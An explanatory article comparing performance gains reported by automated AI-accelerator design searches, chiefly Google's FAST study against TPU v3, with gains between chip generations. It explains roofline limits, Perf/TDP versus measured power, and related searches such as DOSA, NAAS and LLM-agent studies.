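# Gains from automated AI-chip design search compared with gains between hardware generations

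## What is being compared, and in what units?

An AI accelerator is a chip designed mainly to run neural networks, the layered mathematical functions behind current language and image models. Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and Nvidia's data-centre graphics processing units (GPUs) are the most familiar examples. Companies improve accelerators by releasing new generations, each of which usually combines a newer manufacturing technology with design changes. Researchers also write programs that search automatically through possible designs, and some report designs several times more efficient than an existing chip. People state both kinds of gain as multiples, such as 2× or 4×, but the multiples often refer to different quantities, and some describe chips that exist only in a simulator.

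### What an accelerator contains

Running a neural network mostly means multiplying input numbers by weights (values learned in training) and adding up the products. The first TPU, which Google put into its data centres in 2015, shows the main parts of a chip for this work in a simple form. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes a grid of 256 × 256 small circuits, each of which multiplies two 8-bit numbers and adds the product to a running total. The chip also has 28 MiB of memory next to the grid for intermediate results. The weights are stored outside the chip, in 8 GiB of ordinary memory (DRAM) that the TPU reads at 34 gigabytes per second. Data buffers take up 37% of the chip's area and arithmetic circuits 30%.

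Current accelerators have the same parts on a larger scale. The TPU 8i, a 2026 chip for running trained models, has 384 MB of on-chip memory and 288 GB of external memory that it reads at 8,601 gigabytes per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time*. The external memory is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory dies placed beside the processor. The remaining part is the links between chips, which matter because the weights of a large language model no longer fit on one chip, so many chips must share the work and exchange results. XPU.pub's *Google TPUv8* gives the link speed of each TPU 8 chip as 19.2 terabits per second.

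Moving a number usually takes far more energy than calculating with it. To send a bit along a wire, a chip has to charge the wire, which takes ½CV² of energy, where V is the voltage and C, the capacitance, grows with the wire's length. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (Lee and Bruck, 2026) collects published measurements of both. In 45 nm chips, a floating-point operation took 0.4 to 3.7 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while fetching 64 bits from external memory took 1,300 to 2,600. In 7 nm chips, a 32-bit floating-point operation took 1.31 picojoules, but a fetch from ordinary DRAM still took about 1,300. A fetch from HBM takes 250 to 450 picojoules, which is still at least about 200 times the energy of the arithmetic.

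Much of accelerator design is therefore about fetching each number once and using it many times. The TPU's grid is a systolic array, in which each circuit passes values to its neighbour instead of returning them to memory between steps. According to Jouppi's *Architectures for the AI Era* (2025), fetched data is reused more than 100 times, which cuts overhead energy per calculation more than tenfold.

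Memory also limits speed. Engineers estimate the limit with the roofline model:

achievable speed = the smaller of (peak arithmetic speed) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte fetched)

The first TPU had a peak of 92 trillion operations per second (TOPS). MLP0, one of Google's production networks, performed 200 multiply-and-add steps for each byte of weights. The chip's memory could supply 34 billion bytes per second, which limited MLP0 to 13.6 TOPS, counting each step as two operations. Jouppi and colleagues measured 12.3 TOPS. Across the six networks they studied, the same chip achieved between 2.8 and 86 TOPS.

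### How a design search works

A design search is an automated process that proposes accelerator designs, scores them and uses the scores to propose better ones. *Mechanistic Critics for Sample-Efficient NPU Design-Space Exploration* (He, Xue and colleagues, 2026) defines the task as finding the permitted parameter settings that give the lowest latency on a given workload (the network or set of networks that the chip has to run), subject to limits on power, memory and communication.

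In an invented example, a chip has three adjustable parameters: the number of multiplier arrays (2, 4 or 8), the on-chip memory (32, 64 or 128 MB) and the external memory bandwidth (1, 2 or 4 terabytes per second). Each array adds 50 TOPS of peak speed. More on-chip memory lets the chip reuse more data, so the three memory sizes allow 50, 100 and 150 operations per byte fetched, respectively. Each array draws 25 watts, each megabyte of on-chip memory half a watt, and each terabyte per second of bandwidth 50 watts. Total power is limited to 300 watts. The simulator is just the roofline formula, and the score is speed per watt.

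| Trial | Arrays | On-chip memory | Bandwidth | Speed | Power | Score (TOPS per watt) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 32 MB | 1 TB/s | 50 TOPS | 266 W | 0.19 |
| 2 | 4 | 128 MB | 1 TB/s | 150 TOPS | 214 W | 0.70 |
| 3 | 8 | 128 MB | 4 TB/s | 400 TOPS | 464 W | over the limit |
| 4 | 4 | 64 MB | 2 TB/s | 200 TOPS | 232 W | 0.86 |

In trial 1, memory can supply data for only an eighth of the arithmetic, so most of the arrays sit idle while drawing power. Trial 4, which balances memory with arithmetic, is the best of the 27 possible designs.

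A computer can try all the designs when there are only 27, but real searches have far too many options for that. *AgentDSE* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) notes that there can be more than 10²⁰ ways just to assign a network's calculations to the parts of one chip, and that conventional searches typically need tens of thousands of simulator runs. Search methods differ in how they choose the next design to try. Random search picks designs at random, genetic algorithms recombine good ones, Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to past scores, and reinforcement learning trains a policy to make the choices. The newest systems give the results to a language model, which reasons about what to change. Some searches also cover more than the chip itself. Google's FAST, introduced in *A Full-Stack Search Technique for Domain Optimized Deep Learning Accelerators* (Zhang, Huda and colleagues,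 2021), also adjusts the software that schedules work on the chip.

The score can be no more accurate than the simulator. *DOSA* (2025), which searches for better designs by following gradients, calculates energy as the number of accesses to each memory times an assumed energy per access, plus the number of multiplications times an assumed energy per multiplication. The assumed values come from modelling tools for a 40 nm process, so the result is modelled and doesn't require a manufactured chip.

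Human architects also use simulators. Jouppi and colleagues built a performance model of the first TPU and varied its memory bandwidth, clock rate and grid size from a quarter to four times the real values. Quadrupling the bandwidth tripled average performance, while a faster clock barely helped the networks limited by memory bandwidth. Enlarging the grid to 512 × 512 slightly reduced average performance. For example, a 600 × 600 matrix takes nine passes and 18 microseconds on the original grid, but four passes and 32 microseconds on the larger one, because each pass lasts four times as long.

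That exercise is a small design search in which people choose the trials, so automation is a matter of degree. A program can run many more trials and change many parameters at once. People compensate with their understanding of the design, and Wang and colleagues point out that architects infer the bottleneck from a few observations and then decide what to simulate next.

### What changes between generations

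A design search usually alters the architecture, and sometimes the software. A new generation can draw on all of the following:

- The process node, meaning the manufacturing technology, such as 16 nm or 7 nm, that sets how small and efficient transistors are.
- Packaging and memory. One HBM stack delivered 819 gigabytes per second in the 2022 version and 2,048 in the 2026 version, according to Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*. A company can also put more silicon in a package, as Google did with the two-chip TPU 8i Max, which Tom's Hardware's *Google reworks TPU silicon into specialized systems for agents and security* covers.
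- Number format. An 8-bit integer multiplication can take a sixth of the energy and area of a 16-bit floating-point one. Shorter formats save memory traffic too, provided that the network stays accurate.
- Architecture, which covers the number, size and arrangement of the arrays, memories and links. Google's engineers sized the TPU 8i's on-chip memory to hold the working data that reasoning models keep while they write an answer, as Google's *Our eighth generation TPUs* explains.
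- Circuits. Jouppi and colleagues estimated that more time for circuit-level work might have raised the first TPU's clock rate by 50% on the same process.
- Physical layout, the placement of components and wires on the silicon. A tighter layout made room for a second multiplier grid in each core of the third TPU.
- Software. An improved storage allocator reduced the on-chip buffer space that the first TPU's networks needed from 24 MiB to 14 MiB, after the chip had been in service for 18 months.

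Some of these gains make each chip more efficient, and others only make the package bigger. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* describes the TPU 8i Max as having twice the compute and memory bandwidth of the TPU 8i. If it also draws twice the power, its performance per watt is the same as the TPU 8i's.

### Speed, delay and power

Throughput is how many requests a chip finishes per second, and latency is how long one request waits for its answer. Both depend on batch size, the number of inputs the chip processes together. A larger batch raises throughput because the chip can fetch a weight once and apply it to more inputs, but it also raises latency because each input waits for the whole batch.

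A limit on response time can greatly change a comparison. Google's developers required MLP0 to answer 99% of requests within 7 milliseconds. Under that limit, an Nvidia K80 GPU had to use batches of 16 and produced 13,461 answers per second, while the TPU used batches of 200 and produced 225,000, or 16.7 times as many. Without the limit, both chips could use larger batches, and the K80 produced 36,465 answers per second while the TPU produced 280,000, or 7.7 times as many.

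Performance per watt is useful work per second divided by the power drawn while doing it. When the running power is unknown, engineers often divide by thermal design power (TDP) instead, which is the power that a chip's supply and cooling must be able to handle. Zhang and colleagues used this measure, called Perf/TDP, as a stand-in for performance per unit of total cost of ownership, because companies keep that cost, the purchase price plus the lifetime running cost, secret. But chips differ in how close they run to their TDP. The first TPU had a TDP of 75 watts but drew 40 when busy, while Intel's Haswell, a conventional server processor, had a TDP of 145 watts and drew all 145. Replacing TDP with measured power nearly doubles the TPU's advantage over Haswell.

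An accelerator's performance per watt also depends on whether the measurement includes the power of the host server it needs. Jouppi and colleagues found 17 to 34 times Haswell's performance per watt with the host's power included, and 41 to 83 times without it. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025), a survey, recommends reporting the full platform's power, the batch size and the number format, since each can change the result.

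Peak speed and number format also complicate the comparison. In another invented example, an old chip has a peak of 100 TOPS in 8-bit arithmetic and reads memory at 1 terabyte per second. A new chip has a peak of 400 TOPS in 8-bit arithmetic and 800 in 4-bit, and reads memory at 2 terabytes per second. Both draw 200 watts. The workload performs 50 operations per byte in 8-bit form and 100 in 4-bit form, because 4-bit weights take up half the space.

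| Speed used | Both chips in 8-bit | Old chip in 8-bit, new chip in 4-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Achieved | 50 → 100 TOPS: 2× | 50 → 200 TOPS: 4× |
| Peak | 100 → 400 TOPS: 4× | 100 → 800 TOPS: 8× |

All four multiples are correct, and since the power is equal, each is also a gain in performance per watt. The distortion is common because arithmetic has improved faster than memory. Ma and Patterson report that from 2012 to 2022, the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold and their memory bandwidth 17-fold. The gap affects language models most when they generate answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, because memory usually limits that step. Measuring real workloads in one format avoids both problems. SemiAnalysis' *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (2026) compares Google's and Nvidia's chips this way, using the 8-bit format FP8.

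### Four checks on a reported gain

1. Same process node or not? A searched design that a simulator places on a new node will beat an old chip partly through better transistors. The remedy is a die-shrunk baseline, which models the old chip as if a factory had made it on the newer node, so that only the designs differ.

2. One workload or many? A chip that fits one network closely may suit others badly. The first TPU ran Google's six networks between 1.2 and 71 times as fast as Haswell. Even the average depends on the method: 14.5 times if every network counts equally in a geometric mean, and 29.2 if each counts according to its use.

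3. Modelled or measured? Jouppi and colleagues' model was off by 5% to 11% on the individual networks, but they had a working chip to check it against. A newly searched design has none. Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2018), in *A Domain-Specific Architecture for Deep Neural Networks*, remark that most research papers on chip architecture rest on simulations of small, easily portable benchmarks.

4. Peak or achieved? He and colleagues observe that no real workload reaches a chip's full peak. Large matrix multiplications can fill most of a multiplier array, but the attention step of a language model fills noticeably less, and normalisation, which rescales numbers between layers, barely uses it.

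## How much did Google's FAST search gain over TPU v3?

Google's FAST study reported that designs specialised for a single neural network averaged 3.7 times the Perf/TDP of TPU v3, and that one design shared by five networks averaged 2.4 times. Both figures come from a simulator, but the study is still the clearest comparison of searched designs with a production chip, because its authors, most of whom worked at Google, could use the company's own TPU simulator and modelled TPU v3 on the same process node as their designs.

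The first version of the paper, *A Full-stack Accelerator Search Technique for Vision Applications* (Zhang, Huda and colleagues, 2021), applied the method to image networks and reported an average gain of 4 times. The final version, from early 2022, adds the language network BERT and reports a gain of 3.7 times.

TPU v3 dates from 2018 and was Google's current generation when the team developed FAST. Vahdat counted eight generations of TPUs in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (November 2026), so five numbered generations have followed TPU v3. FAST's multiples therefore describe gains over an old chip and don't apply to current ones.

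### Why TPU v3 ran EfficientNet slowly

Much of the gain comes from EfficientNet, a family of image-recognition networks that ranges in size from B0 to B7. EfficientNets reach high accuracy with few calculations, but they run inefficiently on TPU v3. When Zhang and colleagues profiled B7 on TPU v3, it reached only 14.8% of the chip's peak arithmetic speed. A chip with the same peak and no waste would run B7 6.75 times as fast.

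The main cause is an operation called depthwise convolution. A convolution slides a small window of weights across an image, which the network stores as many channels, or layers of numbers. An ordinary convolution combines all the channels to produce each output, while a depthwise convolution handles each channel separately and a second step then mixes them. For a 3 × 3 window, the two steps together need 8 to 9 times less arithmetic than an ordinary convolution.

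TPU v3 does its arithmetic in 128 × 128 systolic arrays, which normally fill up by working on many input channels at once. A depthwise convolution offers only one channel at a time. With a 3 × 3 window there are nine values to work on, so the array can use at most 9/128 of its capacity, or 7%. The effect on B7's running time was large:

| Operation | Share of B7's arithmetic | Share of B7's running time |
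|---|---|---|
| Depthwise convolution | 5% | 65.3% |
| Ordinary convolution | 94.67% | 34.2% |
| Other | 0.33% | 0.5% |

Together with the 14.8% average, these shares imply that ordinary convolutions ran at about 41% of the chip's peak and depthwise ones at about 1%. If the depthwise convolutions had run as efficiently as the ordinary ones, B7 would have run about 2.7 times as fast.

Memory bandwidth was also a limit. TPU v3 can perform 123 trillion operations per second and read 900 gigabytes per second, so a network must perform at least 137 operations per byte fetched to keep its arithmetic units busy. EfficientNet-B7 performs 63, so the roofline formula gives a ceiling of 46% of peak throughput, even if the arrays work perfectly. Larger batches ease this limit for a network such as ResNet-50, an older image model, but help EfficientNets much less. EfficientNets have few weights, and most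 of their memory traffic consists of intermediate results, which grow with the batch.

The usual remedy is fusion, in which the chip passes the result of one operation directly to the next without writing it to external memory. TPU v3's compiler already did some of this. Without any fusion, EfficientNets perform only 13 to 35 operations per byte. Fusing each network's repeating blocks completely would raise this above 200, but that takes a lot of on-chip memory. EfficientNet-B7's largest single operation needs 41 MiB for its inputs and outputs even with one image at a time, while each of TPU v3's two cores has 16 MiB of shared memory.

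Some of FAST's gain on EfficientNet was also available by changing the network and keeping the chip. In *Searching for Fast Model Families on Datacenter Accelerators*, Le and Jouppi likewise found that existing image networks perform too few operations per byte and offer too little parallel work for data-centre chips, and they searched for networks that fit the hardware better. Replacing some depthwise convolutions with ordinary ones made EfficientNet-B7 43% faster on TPU v3. In *Unlocking the Full Potential of Datacenter ML Accelerators*, Li and Jouppi (2022) describe the mismatch more broadly, as a "fast-widening gap" between the peak speed of such chips and the speed that models achieve on them.

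### How the search worked

FAST's hardware template is a grid of processing elements, each with its own systolic array. The search can vary the number of elements, the height and width of their arrays (from 1 to 256), the size and sharing of the small buffers beside them, the size of a large memory that all elements share (up to 256 MB), the number of external memory channels and the batch size. These settings cover several known kinds of accelerator, including designs similar to a TPU, with a few large arrays, and designs similar to research chips built from single multipliers, with many 1 × 1 arrays.

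The paper's first version counts about 10¹⁴ combinations of hardware settings and the final one about 10¹³. Adding the ways to schedule a network's calculations and to fuse its operations brings the total to about 10²³⁰⁰. No single method could handle a space of that size, so Zhang and colleagues divided the work among three tools. Each trial goes as follows:

1. Vizier, Google's general-purpose optimisation program, proposes a set of hardware settings.
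2. The simulator takes the target network and pads the dimensions of its data where necessary, so that they divide evenly among the chip's parts.
3. Timeloop, a scheduling program, looks for the fastest way to run each convolution and matrix multiplication on the proposed hardware. It decides how to cut the operation into pieces, in which order to process them and which array handles which piece.
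4. An integer program, meaning an optimisation problem whose variables must be whole numbers, decides which data should stay in the shared on-chip memory.
5. The resulting speed and power go back to Vizier, which uses them to propose the next design.

The search discards a design if it exceeds the limits on area or TDP, or if Timeloop can't find a valid schedule for it. Vizier learns which regions of the search space tend to contain designs that exceed the limits, and avoids them.

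Each experiment ran 5,000 trials, covering about one in two billion possible hardware configurations. A trial took between 10 minutes and 2 hours, so running them all one after another would take between five weeks and fourteen months. The team compared three ways of choosing the next design for B7, running each five times: random choice, Vizier's default Bayesian method, and a kind of genetic algorithm called Linear Combination Swarm. The genetic algorithm did best after 2,000 trials, and the main experiments used it.

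The integer program in step 4 is what makes a large on-chip memory useful. For each layer of the network, it makes a yes-or-no choice about three blocks of data: the layer's inputs, its outputs and its weights. A yes keeps the block on the chip. The program then minimises the total running time under these rules:

layer time ≥ time with all data in external memory − time saved by each block kept on the chip

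layer time ≥ time with the layer's inputs and outputs on the chip

shared memory ≥ the layer's working space + the blocks kept for it + the weights kept for other layers

Suppose a layer takes 10 microseconds when all its data is in external memory, and that keeping the inputs on the chip would save 4 microseconds, the weights 3 and the outputs 2. Keeping both the inputs and weights on the chip would cut the time to 3 microseconds, unless the layer has a higher minimum time. If that minimum is 5 microseconds, the program does better to use some of the memory for another layer. Weights that stay on the chip take up space throughout the run. Inputs and outputs take up space only briefly, because the program keeps a result only when the next operation uses it. That restriction came from the simulator, and Zhang and colleagues expected larger gains without it. The solver had up to 20 minutes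 per problem and then returned the best answer it had found.

### The simulated baseline

Zhang and colleagues modelled their die-shrunk TPU v3 baseline on the same sub-10 nm process as the new designs, using area and power formulas they had fitted to production chips. The new designs had a power budget similar to that of the real TPU v3, while the die-shrunk version needed only half of it. The same designs would have shown roughly twice the gain in Perf/TDP against the real chip, with the extra factor of two coming from better transistors.

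The team also simulated the speed of the baseline, TPU v3. On the study's networks, the simulator differed from measurements of a real TPU v3 by 8.2% on average and tended to overestimate speed slightly. Comparing simulated speeds for the new designs with measured TPU v3 speeds would therefore have overstated the gain, so the team used simulated speeds for both. An error of 8% is small beside a gain of 3.7 times, but the team could check the simulator only against TPU v3, and its error could be larger on a chip with a very different layout.

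TDP was also an estimate. The team assumed that every component of a chip is fully active at once, as when running a "power virus", a program written to draw as much power as possible. This assumption influenced the designs. A second level of buffers can lower a chip's running power by reducing accesses to more distant memory, but it raises the estimated TDP because the estimate counts the buffers as constantly active. The search produced designs without second-level buffers.

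Perf/TDP may also overstate the saving in electricity. In the simulator, TPU v3 uses only 14% of its arithmetic capacity on B7, so it probably draws much less power than its TDP. A design found by the search that keeps most of its multipliers busy draws power closer to its TDP.

### The gains by network

The study covers 13 workloads: the eight EfficientNets, ResNet-50, two parts of a Google system that reads text in images, and BERT with short inputs (128 tokens) and long ones (1,024 tokens). The largest gain on an EfficientNet was 6.4 times and the largest on BERT 2.7 times. For six of the workloads, the paper gives the Perf/TDP gain of the specialised design:

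| Workload | Gain over die-shrunk TPU v3 |
|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B7 | 3.91× |
| Text recogniser | 2.72× |
| BERT, long inputs | 2.70× |
| ResNet-50 | 2.65× |
| Text-region finder | 2.34× |
| BERT, short inputs | 1.84× |

The average of 3.7 depends heavily on the choice of workloads, because eight of the 13 are EfficientNets. The other five in the table have a geometric mean of 2.4, so the EfficientNets must average about 4.8. A data centre that ran few EfficientNets would have gained less.

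TPU v3 already ran short BERT inputs efficiently, so FAST had less to improve there. TPU v3 is less efficient on long inputs, partly because of softmax, the step that turns BERT's attention scores into proportions. The standard method passes over the scores three times and usually reads and writes external memory on each pass. FAST could choose a two-pass version, which reduces memory traffic but requires more exponential calculations. The two-pass version gave no benefit when fusion was available.

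Designing one chip for several networks lowered Perf/TDP surprisingly little. On a set of five workloads (B7, ResNet-50, the two text-reading networks and BERT with long inputs), designs specialised for each workload averaged 2.8 times the baseline's Perf/TDP, and a single design for all five averaged 2.4 times, or about 15% less. The 2.4 figure is the better one to compare with a new TPU generation, since a production TPU also has to run many networks.

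The study also reports speedups of 3.8 times on average for specialised designs and 3.1 times for the shared one. For these results, the search optimised only for speed and could use the whole power and area budget. The die-shrunk TPU v3 uses only half the power budget and 60% of the area, so the new designs could simply be bigger chips. Unlike the Perf/TDP figures, the speedups therefore combine gains from better design with gains from the extra power and area that a newer process makes available.

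A Stanford laboratory's web page on the work of Zhang and colleagues lists the gain as "up to 3.7×" better performance per watt, but 3.7× is the average, and the measure is Perf/TDP.

### How much came from software

Changing only the scheduling and fusion, while keeping TPU v3's hardware layout, raised simulated speed by a factor of 1.7. Most of this gain probably came from scheduling. In the first version of the study, FAST's fusion method added less than 5% to B7's speed without the hardware changes, because TPU v3 has too little shared memory to use it.

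If Google could have applied the new schedules to existing chips, they would account for a factor of 1.7 in the total gain of 3.7, leaving a factor of about 2.2 for the hardware. Zhang and colleagues warn that the 1.7 is optimistic, because a real TPU v3 might need hardware changes to follow the schedules that Timeloop found.

The same warning applies to the searched designs. They were simulated with Timeloop's best schedules, while the baseline uses TPU v3's actual schedules. To reach the reported speeds, a manufacturer would have to build control circuits and a compiler that could run Timeloop's schedules.

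### FAST-Large and FAST-Small

Zhang and colleagues describe two of the designs in detail. Both came from searches for the best Perf/TDP on B7, and they reach the same score in nearly opposite ways.

| | Die-shrunk TPU v3 | FAST-Large | FAST-Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systolic arrays | 4 of 128 × 128 | 64 of 32 × 32 | 8 of 64 × 32 |
| Peak speed (trillion operations per second) | 123 | 131 | 32 |
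| External memory bandwidth | 900 GB/s | 448 GB/s | 448 GB/s |
| Shared on-chip memory | 2 × 16 MiB | 128 MiB | 8 MiB |
| Operations per byte needed to reach peak | 137 | 292 | 73 |
| Operations per byte that B7 performs | 63 | 383 | 63 |
| Share of arithmetic capacity used | 14% | 61% | 74% |
| Share of power budget | 50% | 40% | 15% |
| Share of area budget | 60% | 70% | 30% |
| Images per second | 210 | 733 | 241 |
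| Perf/TDP | 1 | 3.9 | 3.9 |

FAST-Large and TPU v3 both have 65,536 multipliers, but FAST-Large splits them into 64 small arrays instead of four large ones. The nine values in a 3×3 depthwise filter fill at most 7% of a 128-wide array but 28% of a 32-wide one, so depthwise convolutions waste much less of the chip. Large arrays take less area and power per multiplier, but that helps little on a network that can't fill them.

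The design also has half of TPU v3's external memory bandwidth and four times its shared memory. At 128 MiB, the shared memory is the same size as the large common memory in TPU v4, Google's next generation. With fusion, the extra memory lets the chip hold enough data that B7 performs 383 operations per byte fetched instead of 63, which is more than the 292 the design needs to reach its peak. Fusion cuts the share of time the chip spends waiting for external memory from 63% to 9%.

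FAST-Small does not need fusion because it has only a quarter of TPU v3's multipliers, and a memory bandwidth of 448 gigabytes per second is nearly enough to supply them at 63 operations per byte. It runs B7 slightly faster than TPU v3 with 30% of the power and half the area. A search that optimizes only Perf/TDP would not favor either design.

To find out which features matter, the team changed FAST-Large back towards TPU v3 one feature at a time. Engineers call this an ablation study. Each row after the first shows the Perf/TDP gain that remains after one such change:

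| Design | EfficientNet-B7 | ResNet-50 | BERT, long inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAST-Large | 4.27× | 2.95× | 2.39× |
| With 16 MB of shared memory | 2.26× | 2.20× | 1.22× |
| Without FAST's fusion | 1.91× | 1.74× | 1.05× |
| With 128 × 128 arrays | 2.69× | 1.41× | 1.35× |
| With 32 KB local buffers instead of 8 KB | 3.20× | 2.26× | 1.83× |

Fusion is the most important feature for B7 and BERT, and BERT's gain almost disappears without it. For ResNet-50, the small arrays matter most. The smaller local buffers have the least effect on all three networks. Unlike the other features, they save power but barely change the speed.

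The features also depend on one another. For B7, removing fusion alone divides the gain by 2.2, and shrinking the shared memory alone divides it by 1.9. These losses overlap because the memory is there to make fusion possible. With fusion switched off, the large memory uses more power without adding speed, so the result is worse than with the small memory. Small arrays have a similar limitation, since faster arithmetic doesn't help a chip that is waiting for data. An engineer who tried these changes one at a time on TPU v3 could easily have rejected each of them, whereas a search that changes hardware and software together can find the combination.

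FAST-Large's gain on B7 is 3.9 times in the table of designs but 4.27 times in the ablation table, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The speed and power figures don't show which is right, because the power figures are too heavily rounded. On ResNet-50, FAST-Large has a gain of 2.95 times even though it came from a search on B7, while the design specialised for ResNet-50 has a gain of only 2.65 times. Either the ablation used a slightly different baseline, or 5,000 trials were too few to find the best design for ResNet-50. Both gaps are around 10%, so the second digit of these multiples means little.

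### From 609 to 11 milliseconds

EfficientNet-B7's latency falls from 609 milliseconds on the die-shrunk TPU v3 to 11 milliseconds on FAST-Large, a factor of about 55. FAST-Large has 3.5 times the throughput, and the rest of the reduction comes from a smaller batch size.

If a chip processes one batch at a time, its latency is the batch size divided by the throughput. TPU v3 has two cores, each of which works on a batch of 64 images, so the chip handles 128 images at once. FAST-Large has a single core and handles 8:

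TPU v3: 128 images ÷ 210 images per second = 0.609 seconds

FAST-Large: 8 images ÷ 733 images per second = 0.011 seconds

The batch is 16 times smaller and the throughput 3.5 times higher, and 16 × 3.5 is about 56, which matches the 55 apart from rounding. One TPU v3 core handles 64 images at 105 per second, so compared with a single core the batch is 8 times smaller and the throughput 7 times higher, which gives the same product.

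A TPU v3 with smaller batches would also return results sooner, so the figure of 55 doesn't measure how much faster the new hardware is. FAST-Large's advantage is that it can keep throughput high with a batch size of 8. Small batches also suit fusion, because the intermediate results for fewer images fit more easily in on-chip memory.

This matters for services with a time limit. MLPerf, an industry benchmark, allows 15 milliseconds for image classification. At its simulated rate, a TPU v3 core processes 1.6 images in that time, so it could meet the limit only with a batch of one, and only if the smaller batch didn't lower that rate. FAST-Large meets the limit with its normal batch. FAST-Small, which still uses batches of 64, takes 265 milliseconds. Zhang and colleagues therefore prefer FAST-Large for data centres, even though the two designs have the same Perf/TDP.

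### What the designs leave out

TPU v3 can train networks as well as run them, and thousands of the chips can work together. FAST's designs only run trained networks, each on a single chip. Hardware for training and for communication between chips takes up area and power, so some of the gain may come from dropping functions that Google needed in TPU v3. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their designs lack some of TPU v3's features. They expected specialised chips to fill a niche alongside general-purpose ones, and estimated that a few thousand chips would recover the cost of a design. They also suggested running the search on a much larger set of networks to propose future general-purpose accelerators.

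Training makes the search harder. A chip that only runs a network can discard each intermediate result as soon as the next operation has used it, and FAST's fusion relies on this. During training, the chip needs those results again when it works backwards through the network to adjust the weights, so it must either store them, which takes memory, or recalculate them. *Integrated Hardware Architecture and Device Placement Search* (2024) presents Phaze, a search that includes this choice. Phaze also varies how many inputs each chip processes at a time and how to divide a model among many chips.

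## What gains do other searches report, up to today's AI agents?

Zhang and colleagues compared FAST with a chip Google was already using. Other studies often compare their results with something else, such as an open-source template design or the best design from a rival search method. A gain over a rival method reflects the quality of the search, and it can be large even when the resulting chip is ordinary.

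*DOSA*, first published in 2023, compares its search with both other search methods and hand-designed hardware, using the energy-delay product (EDP), the energy a task takes multiplied by the time it takes. With a similar number of trial designs, DOSA achieved an EDP 12.59 times better than Bayesian optimisation and 2.80 times better than random search. Against hand-designed versions of Gemmini, an open-source accelerator, the improvement was only 1.82 times. By these figures, Bayesian optimisation did 4.5 times worse than random search, so much of the 12.59-fold improvement comes from a weak baseline.

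EDP also gives larger multiples than performance per watt. A watt is a joule per second, so performance per watt is work per joule. If a chip runs twice as fast at the same power, each task takes half the time and half the energy. Performance per watt doubles, but EDP improves fourfold because it multiplies energy by time. If time and energy contributed equally to DOSA's 1.82-fold EDP gain, each improved by a factor of 1.35.

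### Gains over existing AI chips

For each of several existing designs, *NAAS* (Lin, Yang and Han, 2021) searched for a better one that used no more processing elements, on-chip memory or internal bandwidth. It chose the sizes of the parts, the connections between processing elements and the way the software divides up the work. Its evolutionary method draws a set of random designs, keeps the best and draws the next set from the region around them.

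The baselines were Google's Edge TPU, a small accelerator for devices outside data centres; two sizes of NVDLA, an open-source Nvidia design; and two research designs, Eyeriss and ShiDianNao. All the results are modelled.

| Baseline | Networks | Speedup | Energy saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge TPU | Three large image networks | 2.6× | 1.1× |
| NVDLA, 1,024 elements | Three large image networks | 2.2× | 1.1× |
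| Eyeriss | Three small mobile networks | 4.4× | 2.1× |
| NVDLA, 256 elements | Three small mobile networks | 1.7× | 1.4× |
| ShiDianNao | Three small mobile networks | 4.4× | 4.9× |

Since performance per watt is work per joule, the last column is also the gain in performance per watt. Against the Edge TPU it is only 10%, because the searched design draws about 2.4 times as much power while it works. The search probably kept more of the multipliers busy, which saves time but not the energy of each multiplication. (The paper's introduction pairs some of these multiples with different baselines, and its results section is the fuller account.)

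As with FAST, much of the gain came from changing hardware and software together. Within the Edge TPU's limits, searching over connections and software as well as sizes made EDP 3.52 times better on VGG and 1.42 times better on MobileNetV2 than searching over sizes alone.

A search can also change the neural network. With Eyeriss's resources, Lin and colleagues' combined search improved EDP by 4.88 times over Eyeriss running ResNet-50 and raised accuracy by 2.7%. The abstract gives the EDP gain as 4.4 times. In *Rethinking Co-design of Neural Architectures and Hardware Accelerators* (2021), Zhou, Dong and colleagues at Google searched network and Edge TPU-style hardware settings together and reported cutting energy use by up to half at the same accuracy.

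By 2026, language-model agents had taken over choosing the designs in many studies. In *Do AI Agents Understand Computer Architecture?*, Sharan, Chirkov and Abbasloo (2026) asked an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 to improve a simulated Nvidia A100 GPU. The agent could change 15 parameters, including the number of cores, the sizes of the caches (small, fast memories) and the shape of the matrix units. It could not change the process node or the external memory bandwidth, and it had to stay within an area budget. The workload was nine matrix multiplications.

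The best design finished the set in 709.9 microseconds, while a simulated H200, a newer Nvidia GPU, took 750.1. This made the design 1.06 times as fast as the H200 and 1.28 times as fast as the simulated A100. The score measured only speed, not performance per watt. Sharan and colleagues attribute the design's advantage over the H200 to specialisation and do not regard it as a better accelerator in general.

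They mainly wanted to know whether the agent uses knowledge of hardware or just searches well, so they ran the same task with the names removed. The agent then saw 15 anonymous variables with values between 0 and 1. In some runs a second agent, the critic, reviewed the results so far and suggested where to look next.

| Condition | Average best time (microseconds) | Simulator runs |
|---|---|---|
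| Named parameters, no critic | 718.9 | 58 |
| Named parameters, with critic | 744.2 | 128 |
| Anonymous parameters, with critic | 781.0 | 151 |
| Anonymous parameters, no critic | 819.9 | 194 |

Without a critic, the agent given the parameter names found designs that were 12.3% faster on average, with 70% fewer simulator runs. The average run with anonymous parameters did not match the H200. Judging by the logs, the agent also reasoned about the hardware. In one run it shrank the caches to make room for more cores, saw one of the multiplications slow by 9%, and concluded that the chip needed the larger caches.

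The best single designs were much closer together. The agent with anonymous parameters and a critic reached 719.3 microseconds in its best run, about 1% slower than the best design overall. Many different designs came close to the optimum, so a blind search could eventually find one. Each condition had only five or six runs, and Sharan and colleagues call the findings preliminary.

*ArchAgent* (Emani and Manjusha, 2026) reports a larger gain, but its agents choose among known types of chip and network rather than designing chips. They also divide a computing facility's one megawatt of power between the types they choose. Averaged across AI and scientific computing tasks, the best combination had a modelled speed 1.93 times that of a facility filled with Nvidia H100 GPUs. The gain was 1.72 times for training language models and 1.67 times for running them. A solver for systems of equations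 raised the average with a gain of 4.76 times.

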